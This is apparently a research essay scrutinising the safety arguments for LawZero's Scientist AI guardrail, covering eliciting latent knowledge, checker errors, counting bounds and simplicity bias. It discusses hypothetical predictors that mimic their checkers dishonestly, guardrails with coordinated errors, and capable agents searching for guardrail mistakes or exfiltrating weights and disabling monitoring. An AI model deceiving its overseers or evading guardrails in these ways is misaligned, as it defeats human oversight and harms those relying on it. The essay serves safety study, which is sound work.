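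Christiano and colleagues began with the opposite intuition, that the direct translator would be simpler. Their predictor models the vault and need not contain a model of the person answering the questions. A human simulator must therefore include one, with all its concepts and the relations among them, while a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. They then found a counterexample. The length of a human simulator depends only on how complex the human model is, but a translator gets longer as the predictor's model moves away from human concepts. The definition of "the diamond is on the pedestal" is short if the predictor represents the room as rigid objects, but it grows with each layer as the representation moves to molecules, atoms or fields, until the human simulator is shorter.

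A general predictor trained on human writing has to model people anyway, so it is more like Hubinger's programs than like the vault's predictor. In a more capable predictor, better knowledge of language would shorten the description of honest translation, but concepts that people lack would lengthen it, and a better model of the checkers would make mimicry more accurate. Which of these effects matters most is an open question, and I don't expect description length alone to settle it.

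Other preferences might do better. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising computation time. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so a translator can look this up, while a simulator must also work out what a person would conclude. The translator loses this advantage if human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation to reproduce, but they saw more hope in this approach than in penalising complexity. Christiano also proposed a modified simplicity prior that would keep only models of people whose answers agree with the honest map's. Knowing English would then save bits in describing the people, which would offset some of the bits needed to describe the honest map. Hubinger found several ways to defeat this proposal. One version requires agreement only on questions that the modelled person understands. A person who understands nothing meets this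 condition trivially, so it rules out too little to save many bits.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The comparison so far assumes that every verdict in training is correct. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce a mimic: it can reuse machinery that already predicts people, and the training data can contain predictable errors. Such errors can outweigh a large advantage in length for the honest program. Suppose a hidden theft gets into the training data with the label "still there". If the honest program gave that label a probability of 1% and the simulator gave it 99%, the label favours the simulator by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. A thousand such labels among a million would favour the simulator by about 6,600 bits.

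In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about errors of this kind. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects in which one variable is the system's decision and another is its score. In the vault example, the decision D is the answer about the diamond, and the score is 1 if D matches the verdict E and 0 otherwise. The score cannot depend directly on Y, because the developers do not observe Y. An answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the system considers most probable. A system is robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected score in every situation under consideration, including those in which some of the causes have changed.

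The checker makes "learnable mistakes" if, in some training situation, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the system can observe. By the theorem, if the checker makes such mistakes, every robustly capable system is a dishonest evaluation simulator. In outline, the best-scoring answer in such a situation is the most probable verdict, but a system this capable has a good enough model of the world to identify a different answer as more likely to be true.

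The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The system makes a single decision, which affects nothing except its score, and no one policy is best in every situation. Even then, the result covers almost all such environments, not all of them.
- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The checker reports an honest best guess based on a correct model of the world, which the researchers themselves call too optimistic.

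Real systems are not perfectly capable, so an occasional learnable mistake by the checker won't necessarily turn one into a simulator. But the theorem shows that making systems more capable does not solve the problem, because the most capable systems must learn the mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues also considered a checker who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. They proved that if the training method does not favor any robustly capable system over another, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two scoring rules, one that rewards the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards agreement with the checker's verdict. The same policies are best under both rules in training. The rules reward opposite answers when a theft is hidden, which happens only outside training.

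The theorem depends on its definition of "indifferent": a method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A method with a simplicity bias may not be indifferent. If training reliably favors shorter functions, it will avoid the simulator when the honest map is 100 bits shorter and favor the simulator when the mimicking map is shorter. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the question about Occam's razor. It also gives no probabilities. A method that produced a simulator once in a million runs would still count as one that "may" produce it, so the result rules out a guarantee of honesty but not a high degree of confidence in it.

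Both theorems concern single best guesses, although Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. For a system that returns probabilities and learns from verdicts, errors too small to change the best guess also matter. If the system is trained with a squared penalty, (p − E)², its expected penalty is lowest when p equals the probability that the verdict E is 1. Suppose the light in the vault is poor, and the diamond might be there 80% of the time while the guard reports it there 95% of the time. The best guess is "there" in either case, so the guard makes no learnable mistake in the theorem's sense, but training still pushes the system towards 95% rather than 80%.

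Random errors also distort a system's probabilities, though Friedl and colleagues note that if mistakes are mere noise, the system may still have an incentive to give honest best guesses. If the guard gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time at random, a claim that is 99% likely to be true has only an 89.2% chance of a favourable verdict. A system trained on the guard's verdicts would learn to return 89.2%, and it would look perfectly calibrated if its record were scored against those same verdicts.

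### Recording who said what

LawZero's main reply is to stop treating verdicts as labels. For contested claims, Scientist AI's data record only who said what, so the guard's verdict would enter as a dated note by the guard, and whether the diamond is there would be a hidden variable. In the design that Bengio and colleagues describe, a component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that might account for a record. Whenever somebody has asserted a claim, the Explainer's proposals must include whether the claim is true. The predictor estimates the probability that it is true and uses that estimate to predict the record, so a bad estimate can raise the training loss. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says this forces the model to commit to whether what a person said was true, as well as whether the person said it.

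This improves on the vault's training method because it treats "the guard will write that the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" as different questions, so a predictor can learn the guard's mistakes without repeating them. The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the score rewards agreement with the checker, which isn't true here for ordinary testimony.

The process still needs a checker to decide which records count as direct measurements or proven statements, and so enter the data as plain facts not attributed to a speaker. If a rule counted the camera's picture as a direct measurement of the diamond's position, thefts hidden from the camera would enter the data as false facts. Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors may occasionally happen, and recommend data-quality checks and more caution in the outputs. Even if the training data contained no errors, "the diamond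 is there" could come to mean "the data pipeline would record the diamond as there".

Their case for accuracy depends on three assumptions. One, which they call factual latent dominance, is that with enough data, the best causal explanations typically give a central role to facts about the world and do not rely only on what people said. Beliefs usually have causes in the world, and one fact can explain many statements by different people. For example, a theft would explain a thief's sudden wealth, a dealer's evasive letter and a jeweller's report that the stone in the vault is glass.

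This is plausible, but it does not distinguish between the rivals. Hubinger's two programs share a world model that includes the theft, and they differ only in how they answer questions about the diamond.

The premise that bears on the answers is "adequate natural language semantics". Bengio and colleagues assume that, given enough data and computation, the predictor will not confidently exclude the intended meaning of a question unless the data strictly rule it out. Their supporting argument, which they call semantic anchoring, is that a hidden meaning that diverged from the intended one would take extra bits to describe and would explain the records less well.

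The vault example shows how well this works against the verdict reading, on which "the diamond is there" means "the guard would say that the diamond is there". Suppose the data contain 100 thefts that the guard missed and that later came to light, and that for each one the true reading gives the jeweller's eventual report a 50% probability while the verdict reading gives it 1%. The verdict reading then loses 5.6 bits per theft relative to the true reading, or about 560 in total. Because it applies a single rule to all cases, this evidence also counts against it for thefts that never come to light. A reading with an exception clause can limit the exception to claims that leave no traces, but an evaluation simulator is simple because it has no such clause, so it can be refuted wherever its checker is found to have been wrong.

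A more refined reading, in which "the diamond is there" means "a well-informed investigator would conclude that the diamond is there", would still fit this evidence. It agrees with the jeweller, and it departs from the truth only for thefts that no investigator could detect. The predictor would still need a variable for the theft itself, under some other name, to explain the thief's wealth, so the refined reading adds to the description length. But the addition could be small, perhaps a few tens of bits, because one general rule linking factual questions to the investigator's conclusions would cover every claim.

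The assumption about meaning would still help a guardrail if both readings remained possible. Suppose a predictor is asked whether someone has stolen the diamond, and the answer is 99% on the true reading and 1% on the verdict reading. If the predictor weighted the two equally, it would return 50%, which is enough to trigger a guardrail that blocks anything above 1%. The answer would be safe but not calibrated, since nearly all the suspected thefts rated at 50% would be real. This also requires the predictor to keep both readings open rather than settle on the verdict reading, which is part of what the premise assumes.

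The remaining premise is about convergence. Let Q_t be the predictor after t steps of training and P_n the ideal Bayesian posterior that it is supposed to approximate. Bengio and colleagues assume that there is a margin δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that the share of deployment queries with

|Q_t − P_n| > δ_t

also shrinks to zero. Their result about caution follows from this almost immediately. For example, queries on which the predictor returns more than 95% while the ideal posterior is below 90% become vanishingly rare.

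Deployment queries include uncheckable ones. If a fixed share of deployment queries concern hidden thefts, and the ideal posterior gets those right, then an evaluation simulator violates the accuracy argument's assumption. The argument therefore rules out the rival by assumption and does not show that training avoids it. The guarantee also concerns shares of queries, so if one query in a million involves a hidden theft, a predictor could be wrong about every one of them and still be within a millionth of the limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence on rare queries can persist after any finite amount of training.

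They expect convergence because the design requires a training objective whose only minimum is the ideal posterior, on every query in a large family, including queries about hidden facts. Under such an objective, the simulator would have a higher loss than the honest predictor instead of tying with it, so training would favor the honest predictor. Such an objective is hard to construct because nobody can compute the ideal posterior exactly. A practical one would have to score answers about hidden facts by how well they cohere with one another and with the records.

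Christiano and colleagues examined a similar idea, penalizing answers that look inconsistent across inputs. They suspected that some dishonest strategy could always pass the consistency checks, and that finding it might take less computation than honest translation. They called their argument far from watertight, and thought that some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

Bengio does not claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In Bengio's account, the system might know things and not report them, but with enough data and computation its confident statements would be trustworthy, and users could treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. This protects users when the system withholds what it knows, but not when a simulator confidently reports no theft, unless training has already ruled the simulator out. When asked which part of the programme might be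 hardest, Bengio said that a drift in the meaning of the hidden variables could not be completely excluded, and suggested testing whether their meanings match those in an ordinary language model. Such a test would detect strange meanings, but it would be less good at detecting the reading "what informed people would conclude", because an ordinary language model learns mostly from what people have concluded.

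The 2026 paper proposes more direct tests, such as paraphrases, translations, contradictions and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or about somebody's claim. A simulator with a coherent picture of its checker could pass the paraphrase and translation tests. The paired questions are more useful if they include cases where the testers know the checker is wrong.

### Questions that the world resolves and questions that judges resolve

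How seriously to take this rival depends on where the training answers come from. A rain gauge can settle a question about rainfall without anyone's opinion, but someone usually has to judge whether an essay is fair or an action harmful. Another example from Friedl and colleagues falls between these cases. A system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Running the code would resolve some of those cases without the engineer. If the feedback is always correct, there are no learnable mistakes, and a system rewarded for correct answers does best by reporting what it believes.

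When a predictor is trained only on questions settled by real events, its training signal involves no judge. An evaluation simulator would need extra bits to specify a judge, without becoming more accurate, so the simplicity argument is somewhat stronger for these questions. When judges supply the answers, the simulator describes the process that produced the labels, and every predictable error the judges make is evidence for the simulator.

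But events settle questions about what instruments will show more often than questions about the facts people care about. The vault's predictor could be perfectly calibrated about what the camera will show tomorrow while giving wrong answers about the diamond. This difference matters little for rainfall, because few people have a motive to tamper with a gauge, but it matters a lot for a guardrail that evaluates a capable AI agent's plans, since some of those plans may alter the instruments that would reveal the harm.

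Developers can narrow the gap by splitting questions up. "Will this action cause serious harm at the hospital?" includes "Will the patient database be offline for more than an hour?", which developers can check against a computer log if nobody has altered it. It also includes whether the outage would matter to patients and whether the agent intended it, which no log shows. A good track record on outages would be evidence about part of the guardrail's answer. The rest would depend on how the predictor had learned to treat questions that need judgement.

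They can also create cases in which the usual checker is wrong and somebody else knows the truth. The vault's owner might secretly replace the diamond with a fake, let the guard report that all is well, and train the predictor on the true answer. Each case favours the honest predictor over a simulator of the guard by 6.6 bits, so 76 of them would overcome a handicap of 500 bits. The cases would not count against a simulator of the owner, because the owner supplied the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this regress by training a language model on evaluators of differing reliability, in the hope that it will extrapolate to an ideal one. The model's inductive bias again determines whether it extrapolates to the truth or to the opinions of a slightly better judge.

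## Counting predictors instead of measuring them

Comparing description lengths gave no firm odds. A counting argument doesn't need those lengths, because it gives equal weight to every possibility that fits the evidence.

Suppose a predictor assigns a 90% probability to each of ten claims that nobody has checked. Each claim is true or false, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. Exactly nine claims are true in ten of these combinations, because any one of the ten claims could be the false one. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, the chance that the frequency of true claims matches the stated 90% is 10/1,024, or about 1%. If each claim instead had an independent 90% chance of being true, exactly nine would be true about 39% of the time. For 100 claims, if all combinations are equally likely, the chance that between 84 and 96 are true is about one in a trillion.

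### Why equal weights prevent learning

The predictor's track record makes no difference to this count. Suppose people have checked 1,000 other claims that the predictor put at 90%, and 900 were true. There are 2^1,010 ways to assign truth or falsity to all 1,010 claims. The record rules out all but 1,024 of them, and these differ only on the ten unchecked claims, so each unchecked claim still has a one-half chance of being true. The result would be the same if all 1,000 checked claims had been false, so anyone who reasoned this way could never learn from experience.

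The count also gives poor predictions wherever people can test it. If 90 of the next 100 checked claims are true, that result is about 10^16 times more likely if each claim had a 90% chance of being true than if each had a 50% chance.

Rudolf Carnap met this problem while building an inductive logic in the 1940s. His "state description" is a complete description of a small world, which says of each thing whether it has each property. If all state descriptions get equal weight, the things are independent, so we learn nothing about the rest by observing some of them. Carnap proposed giving equal weight to each possible number of things with a property, then dividing that weight equally among the arrangements with that number. On this scheme, the chance that exactly nine of the ten claims are true starts at 1/11. After 900 successes in 1,000 checks, the next claim is true with probability (900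 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or 89.9%, and the chance that exactly nine of the next ten are true rises to about 39%.

But the record affects the uncheckable claims only if they belong to the same population as the checked ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes Carnap's initial measure as relative to a framework, and a framework can treat the two sorts of claim as separate populations. If it gave each sort its own predicate and applied the scheme to each separately, every number of true uncheckable claims from zero to ten would be equally likely, however good the checked record was. Putting both sorts in one population assumes that the predictor handles them alike, which is most of what general calibration asserts. Carnap's repair therefore can't establish general calibration, though the plain count gave no reason to doubt it.

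### Three groups of predictors

The earlier count of 10^104 sets of answers held the facts fixed and varied the predictor's answers about them. The same kind of count can also separate harmful errors from harmless ones. A guardrail might have to assess 100 proposed actions whose harmfulness nobody will ever be able to check. Twenty of them are successive steps in a single harmful plan, which fails if the guardrail blocks any step. For each action, the predictor can return an estimate that is calibrated, too low or too high. That makes 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible predictors, all with the same answers on checked questions.

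| Group | Estimates for the 100 uncheckable actions | Share of all predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated everywhere | Calibrated for all 100 | 1 in 5 × 10^47 |
| Coordinated errors | Too low for all 20 steps of the plan | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Scattered errors | Any other pattern | Nearly all |

Allowing up to five errors in the first group would raise its share only to about 1 in 2 × 10^38. A typical predictor in this count is wrong about two actions in three. It still stops the plan, because the plan gets through only if the predictor errs in the same direction twenty times in a row.

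The count is therefore reassuring about the plan, but it gives a much stronger reason to expect miscalibration, because predictors with coordinated errors outnumber fully calibrated ones by about 10^38 to 1. Anyone who relies on equal weights to expect safety must also accept what they imply about calibration, unless there is an independent reason to use them in only one of the two cases.

### The safety bound

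Bengio and colleagues use a counting argument only to support the claim that coordinated errors are rare. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced their safety argument, says the danger is that systems trained to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes can acquire goals unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with a harmful goal would have to give many misleading answers that all served that goal, and that very few predictors do.

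Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gave an earlier version that used Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, and winning takes about a hundred good moves, then a player who moves at random has a 0.01^100, or 10^−200, chance of finding a winning line. Bengio measures agency by the logarithm of such a number and concludes that predictors that steer people towards a goal occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

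In the 2026 version, the designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. Before the system releases a prediction, the guardrail estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with releasing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the prediction.

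A predictor can still be dangerous behind this guardrail, because the guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues define the remaining risk of a predictor Q as

a(Q) = log-odds of H with Q in use behind the guardrail − log-odds of H if the system always abstains,

or zero if the difference is negative. They call Q dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers set. Suppose H has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the system always abstains and 1 in 100 if people use Q. The log-odds then rise by about 4.6, so Q is dangerous if the limit is 1. A stricter limit leaves less risk in the predictors that pass, but it puts more predictors in the dangerous set.

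The training loss, J, measures how far a predictor is from the ideal Bayesian posterior. A loss band is the set of predictors whose loss falls within one of a series of narrow, equal-width intervals, so its members are about equally far from the posterior. Training changes how accurate predictors are, so we have to compare predictors within a band to tell whether training also makes dangerous ones more common among those that are equally accurate.

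Two quantities describe this. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation, before training begins. C_bad is a limit on enrichment: at every step of training and in every band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was in that band at initialisation. Write ν_t(B) for the probability that the predictor is in band B after t steps. The probability that it is dangerous is then

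Σ ν_t(B) × (dangerous fraction of B at step t)
≤ Σ ν_t(B) × C_bad × (dangerous fraction of B at initialisation)
≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ ν_t(B)
= C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to one. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialisation, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, then at most one training run in a million yields a dangerous predictor.

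The proof is correct and, as Bengio and colleagues say, purely algebraic once one grants the limit on enrichment. Whether the bound is useful depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and with finitely many bands some finite value always exists, provided that training cannot reach sets of predictors that had zero probability at initialisation. But if that value is as large as 1/R_shell, the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

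Another condition is that the ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail. It may not be, because many individually acceptable releases can add up. If each of 1,000 releases raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the increases added, the total would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the posterior is unsafe, predictors very close to it are dangerous too, and training aims at those predictors. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this condition for each deployment. If it holds, their accuracy argument already implies safety in the limit of unlimited training. The count is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before reaching that limit.

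### What could keep enrichment small

Bengio and colleagues' argument that C_bad is small relies on a property they call consequence-invariance. Training uses a fixed dataset and may not reward or select a predictor for what happens after people start using it. Even choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their errors in deployment would break this rule.

The formal definition uses a shuffle of the future that preserves the past and all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with mirror symmetry around zero cannot steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull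 towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It can still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this exception, and they require only the training process to be symmetric, because half-trained predictors almost certainly won't be.

This condition removes the most direct cause of coordinated errors, which is rewarding them, but other causes remain. If most of the experts in the training data underestimate the same danger, a predictor that approximates the posterior poorly might reproduce their mistake across thousands of questions, even without feedback from deployment. Bengio and colleagues accept that training might accidentally concentrate on dangerous predictors through some property that also affects the loss, but they consider a large accidental concentration unlikely.

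### The four terms of the refined bound

An appendix to the paper breaks the argument down further. In slightly simpler notation, the dangerous fraction of a band after t steps of training is at most

exp(K_train + K_init + log N − dΨ).

The rarity comes from the last term. The effective number of dimensions in which predictors in the band can differ is d, roughly the number of questions they answer, and Ψ measures how much each dimension adds to the rarity. If the reference distribution is neutral, meaning close to uniform, any particular harmful pattern of errors has a share of at most exp(−dΨ). If N different patterns could cause H, their combined share is at most N exp(−dΨ).

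The other two terms are corrections, needed because real predictors do not come from a neutral distribution. K_init accounts for the possibility that random initialisation favours dangerous patterns more than the neutral distribution does. K_train accounts for the possibility that training does the same, because something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss, happens to correlate with danger. Each correction multiplies the share by the exponential of its value.

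In the simplest case, Bengio and colleagues treat the predictors in a band as points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where a point's position shows how the predictor's total error is distributed among the dimensions. If d is a million and harm depends on 100 of those dimensions, those 100 contain 1/10,000 of the squared error on average. If causing H requires them to contain 1%, the paper's formula puts the fraction of such predictors below 10^−7,800, which is so small that even large corrections would make little difference.

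The result assumes that harmful errors must be unusually large. Early in training, ordinary errors may already be as large as harmful errors need to be. The 100 dimensions would then need only their average share, for which the formula gives no bound. The errors would still have to point in the right direction. For 100 independent errors, the chance of that is 2^−100, or about 10^−30, which is far less extreme.

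Bengio and colleagues also warn that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss. A flat direction is a way of changing a predictor's answers that hardly changes its loss. Predictors with equal losses can differ greatly along such directions, so large errors there are common. If the 100 harmful dimensions were flat enough to contain 1% of the error in a typical predictor, the threshold in the example would be an ordinary value and dangerous predictors would not be rare.

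Questions nobody can check are the obvious place to look for flat directions. The ideal loss penalizes every error, and the design requires training to give safety-related questions a non-negligible weight. But even if these questions get substantial weight as a class, the ones relevant to any single plan can get very little. If safety questions receive 1% of the weight and a harmful plan depends on one in a million of them, the plan's questions receive a hundred-millionth of the total weight. A practical loss can also score answers about hidden harms only by their coherence, so it might barely penalize an error that stays coherent.

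### Ten thousand errors from one cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Causing it would probably require influencing each user gradually over a long period, and the guardrail would have to misjudge many of the chatbot's replies as safe. With 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, it would have to make 10,000 such errors. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

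This number is tiny almost entirely because we assumed the errors are independent. If 1% of predictors made all 10,000 errors and the other 99% made none, each error would still occur in 1% of predictors, as in the illustration, but the fraction making all of them would also be 1%. If all we know is how common each error is, we can conclude only that this fraction is between zero and 1%.

Even a much rarer shared cause of error would make the figure far too low. For instance, a guardrail might have learned to treat users saying they feel fine as strong evidence of safety. If the chatbot influenced every user to say this, the guardrail would approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If only one predictor in a million had this flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least 10^−6, which exceeds the independent estimate by a factor of 10^19,994. We should expect shared causes of error because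 a neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question. The Go example has a similar weakness. Someone who moves at random will almost never win, but someone who has learned the game uses the same skill to find all hundred good moves.

The one-in-a-million and 1% figures are both invented. Bengio and colleagues call their own figure merely illustrative and point out that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is defined as the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, so it already includes those whose errors have a common cause. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but the illustration gives no reason to think that R_shell is anywhere near 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues describe their case for a small R_shell as a structural argument that nobody has yet established formally for any specific scenario, and say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be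 computed directly in practice.

The illustration also doesn't show the separation of scales that the refined bound needs. 10^−20,000 is about exp(−46,000), or 4.6 in the exponent for each of the 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train to grow at most in proportion to the number of independent errors that the harm requires, but a K_train of 4.6 per error would meet that expectation and still cancel the rarity completely. Their argument works if the rarity grows with the vastly larger number of questions the predictor answers, as it does on the sphere, and the chatbot figure doesn't test whether it does.

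A preference for simplicity makes coordinated errors more likely still. An arbitrary pattern with a share of 10^−20,000 would take about 66,000 bits to specify. The rule "trust users who say they feel fine" produces the same errors and is much shorter. Suppose a distribution halved a predictor's weight for each extra bit, and adding this rule took 50 bits. The predictor with the rule would then have 2^−50, or about 10^−15, of the weight of the same predictor without it. That is small, but far larger than the 10^−20,000 from the count. In the refined bound, the difference would appear as a very large K_init if initialisation favoured simple functions, or as a large K_train if training did.

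So the two arguments for trusting Scientist AI are in tension. The simplicity argument needs training to favour short descriptions, while the counting argument gets its extreme numbers by assuming that errors have no short description. One could still combine them by arguing that simple harmful rules are rare among simple rules, but that claim needs its own evidence, which the vast number of possible questions does not provide. Measurements of how often real networks learn different functions are more directly relevant to that claim.

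The essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that AI will "scheme", or behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Counting arguments that favour safety deserve the same scrutiny.

### Malicious characters and capable agents

The published criticism closest to the problem of shared causes predates the bound. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a reply to the 2025 proposal, objects that the system would be hard to train without human data, and that training on human data brings back an AI that can play a malicious character. A character is a single cause that can affect many answers, so a predictor that answered like a manipulative adviser could mislead people consistently without 10,000 separate accidents.

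Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Besides treating human text as testimony, they would not start training from an existing language model. The ideal posterior can contain a detailed model of a manipulator without acting as one, just as a criminologist can understand fraud without committing it. If the evidence suggested that a manipulator was at work, the ideal posterior would assign a higher probability to harm, which would make the guardrail stricter. The remaining danger is that a trained network's model of the manipulator influences its answers about harm. They argue that the loss penalises this because it departs from the posterior, and that their counting argument implies it is rare. However, any predictor that models people well must already contain most of what it needs to answer as a manipulator would. Training might need to make only a small further change to produce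 such answers, and nobody has measured how often it would do so.

Coordination can also come from outside the predictor, when an AI agent searches for the predictor's errors. In the table of 100 actions, scattered errors were harmless because the plan's twenty steps were fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a capable agent chooses the steps and can find 1,000 ways of carrying out each one. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of them at random, the agent will have about ten approved versions of each step to choose from, and the chance that every step has at least one is more than 99.9%.

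In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a policy much smarter than its guardrail could find proposed actions on which the guardrail is wrong, much as jailbreaks do with the safeguards of current models. He suggested that the predictor should also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject questions where the answer is unreliable. This would help wherever those estimates are accurate, but nobody could confirm their accuracy on uncheckable questions.

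The safety paper excludes adversarial queries. If they were included, many predictors with scattered errors would meet the definition of dangerous, because using them would raise the probability of harm, and R_shell could be large. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one safeguard within a wider architecture, complementary to assurance of the whole system. This is more sensible than relying on the count alone when a guardrail faces a capable agent.

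### Searching for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could refute their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would initialise many predictors independently, train many others, and record the losses of both sets. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. The paper also suggests a test for K_train. Among predictors with matching losses, researchers could check whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimiser predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If these features predicted membership well, training might be able to concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident.

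Both tests are worthwhile, but a successful adversarial search would show only that dangerous predictors exist, not how common they are, because such a search can find one even if they are extremely rare. To estimate what fraction of the predictors in a band are dangerous, researchers need an unbiased sample from that band. They cannot get one by drawing random initialisations when the band has very low loss, because practically no untrained network is that accurate. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics and Bayesian learning that might sample such bands.

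Ordinary training runs are easier to obtain, and researchers can use them to estimate the probability that the theorem bounds, which is more useful than estimating either factor alone. If three runs in 1,000 produced dangerous predictors, the best estimate of that probability would be 0.3%, and C_bad × R_shell would probably be at least about that large. If none did, researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs with no dangerous predictors, and no feasible number of runs could support a figure like 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues agree that such experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot establish it on their own.

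Repeated errors by a single predictor can reveal a shared cause much sooner. Suppose a tester thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a guardrail has a flaw that makes it approve every harmful reply of a certain kind. Without the flaw, the tester expects it to wrongly approve 1% of these replies, with each error independent of the others. Three wrong approvals in a row would then have a probability of one in a million, so after three the odds of a flaw are even. After a fourth, they are 100 to 1 in favour of the flaw. The tester must know that the replies in these tests were harmful. For harms that nobody can recognise, testers need substitute cases whose answers they know, and they must assume that the predictor treats the substitutes and the real cases alike.

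### Harmless predictors that are badly calibrated

We could learn little about calibration from even a very small bound. Suppose a guardrail estimated a 30% chance of harm for every action and blocked anything above 1%. It would block every action, so it would add no risk over abstaining and would not be dangerous in the theorem's sense. But if one action in a thousand is harmful, its estimates are 300 times the actual rate. A predictor that was overconfident only about the motives of long-dead ministers would be just as harmless, and nobody would discover the error.

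Bengio and colleagues' theorem excludes harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and they do not claim that the posterior reflects every relevant hazard. The theorem also measures risk by the posterior's probabilities. If the data contained no trace of a real hazard, the posterior probability of harm might be one in a million, and a predictor that gave the same figure would count as safe. Many such mistakes would make the predictor miscalibrated about hidden hazards without making it dangerous by the paper's definition.

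The rarity of coordinated errors doesn't make calibration likely either, because most of the predictors in the table have scattered errors. Removing the one in 3.5 billion with coordinated errors barely changes the share that are calibrated. A very low loss would guarantee small errors on uncheckable questions if the loss gave those questions enough weight, but this guarantee comes from the accuracy argument, not from the count. We need evidence about which functions training favours to decide between general calibration and scattered errors.

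## Checking that training favours simple functions

Researchers have measured the inductive bias that both arguments depend on, using networks small enough to sample in large numbers. They found that these networks strongly favour simple functions, so giving every function equal weight is a poor way to predict what training produces. The results are much less informative about predictors that are calibrated only where people check.

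### Why some functions are likelier than others

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes the "parameter-function map". Many settings can produce the same function.

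A very small network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows this. It multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a number b, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. If each of these three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve make the network always answer "no", and four make it always answer "yes". The other 11 each give a different function, such as "yes if both inputs are 1". A setting picked at random is therefore twelve times as likely to give "always no" as "yes if both inputs are 1".

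Larger networks have many more such redundancies. A function that ignores some of its inputs leaves many weights free to vary, so a larger share of the possible weight settings produce it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the network and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to their counts puts the most common function at about once in 89 draws and the rarest at about once in 3 × 10^40. Most of that range is extrapolated, because no sample could be large enough to measure how often the rare functions appear.

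They also drew on a theorem about input-output maps in general, which gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it does not guarantee that simple ones are.

### An Occam's razor of a particular strength

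In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, preprint 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied how strong this bias is and what happens when it weakens. They used the same 128 input combinations with a deeper network. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if most of the string consists of copies of earlier stretches. This measure is very low for 128 zeros and high for a series of coin flips.

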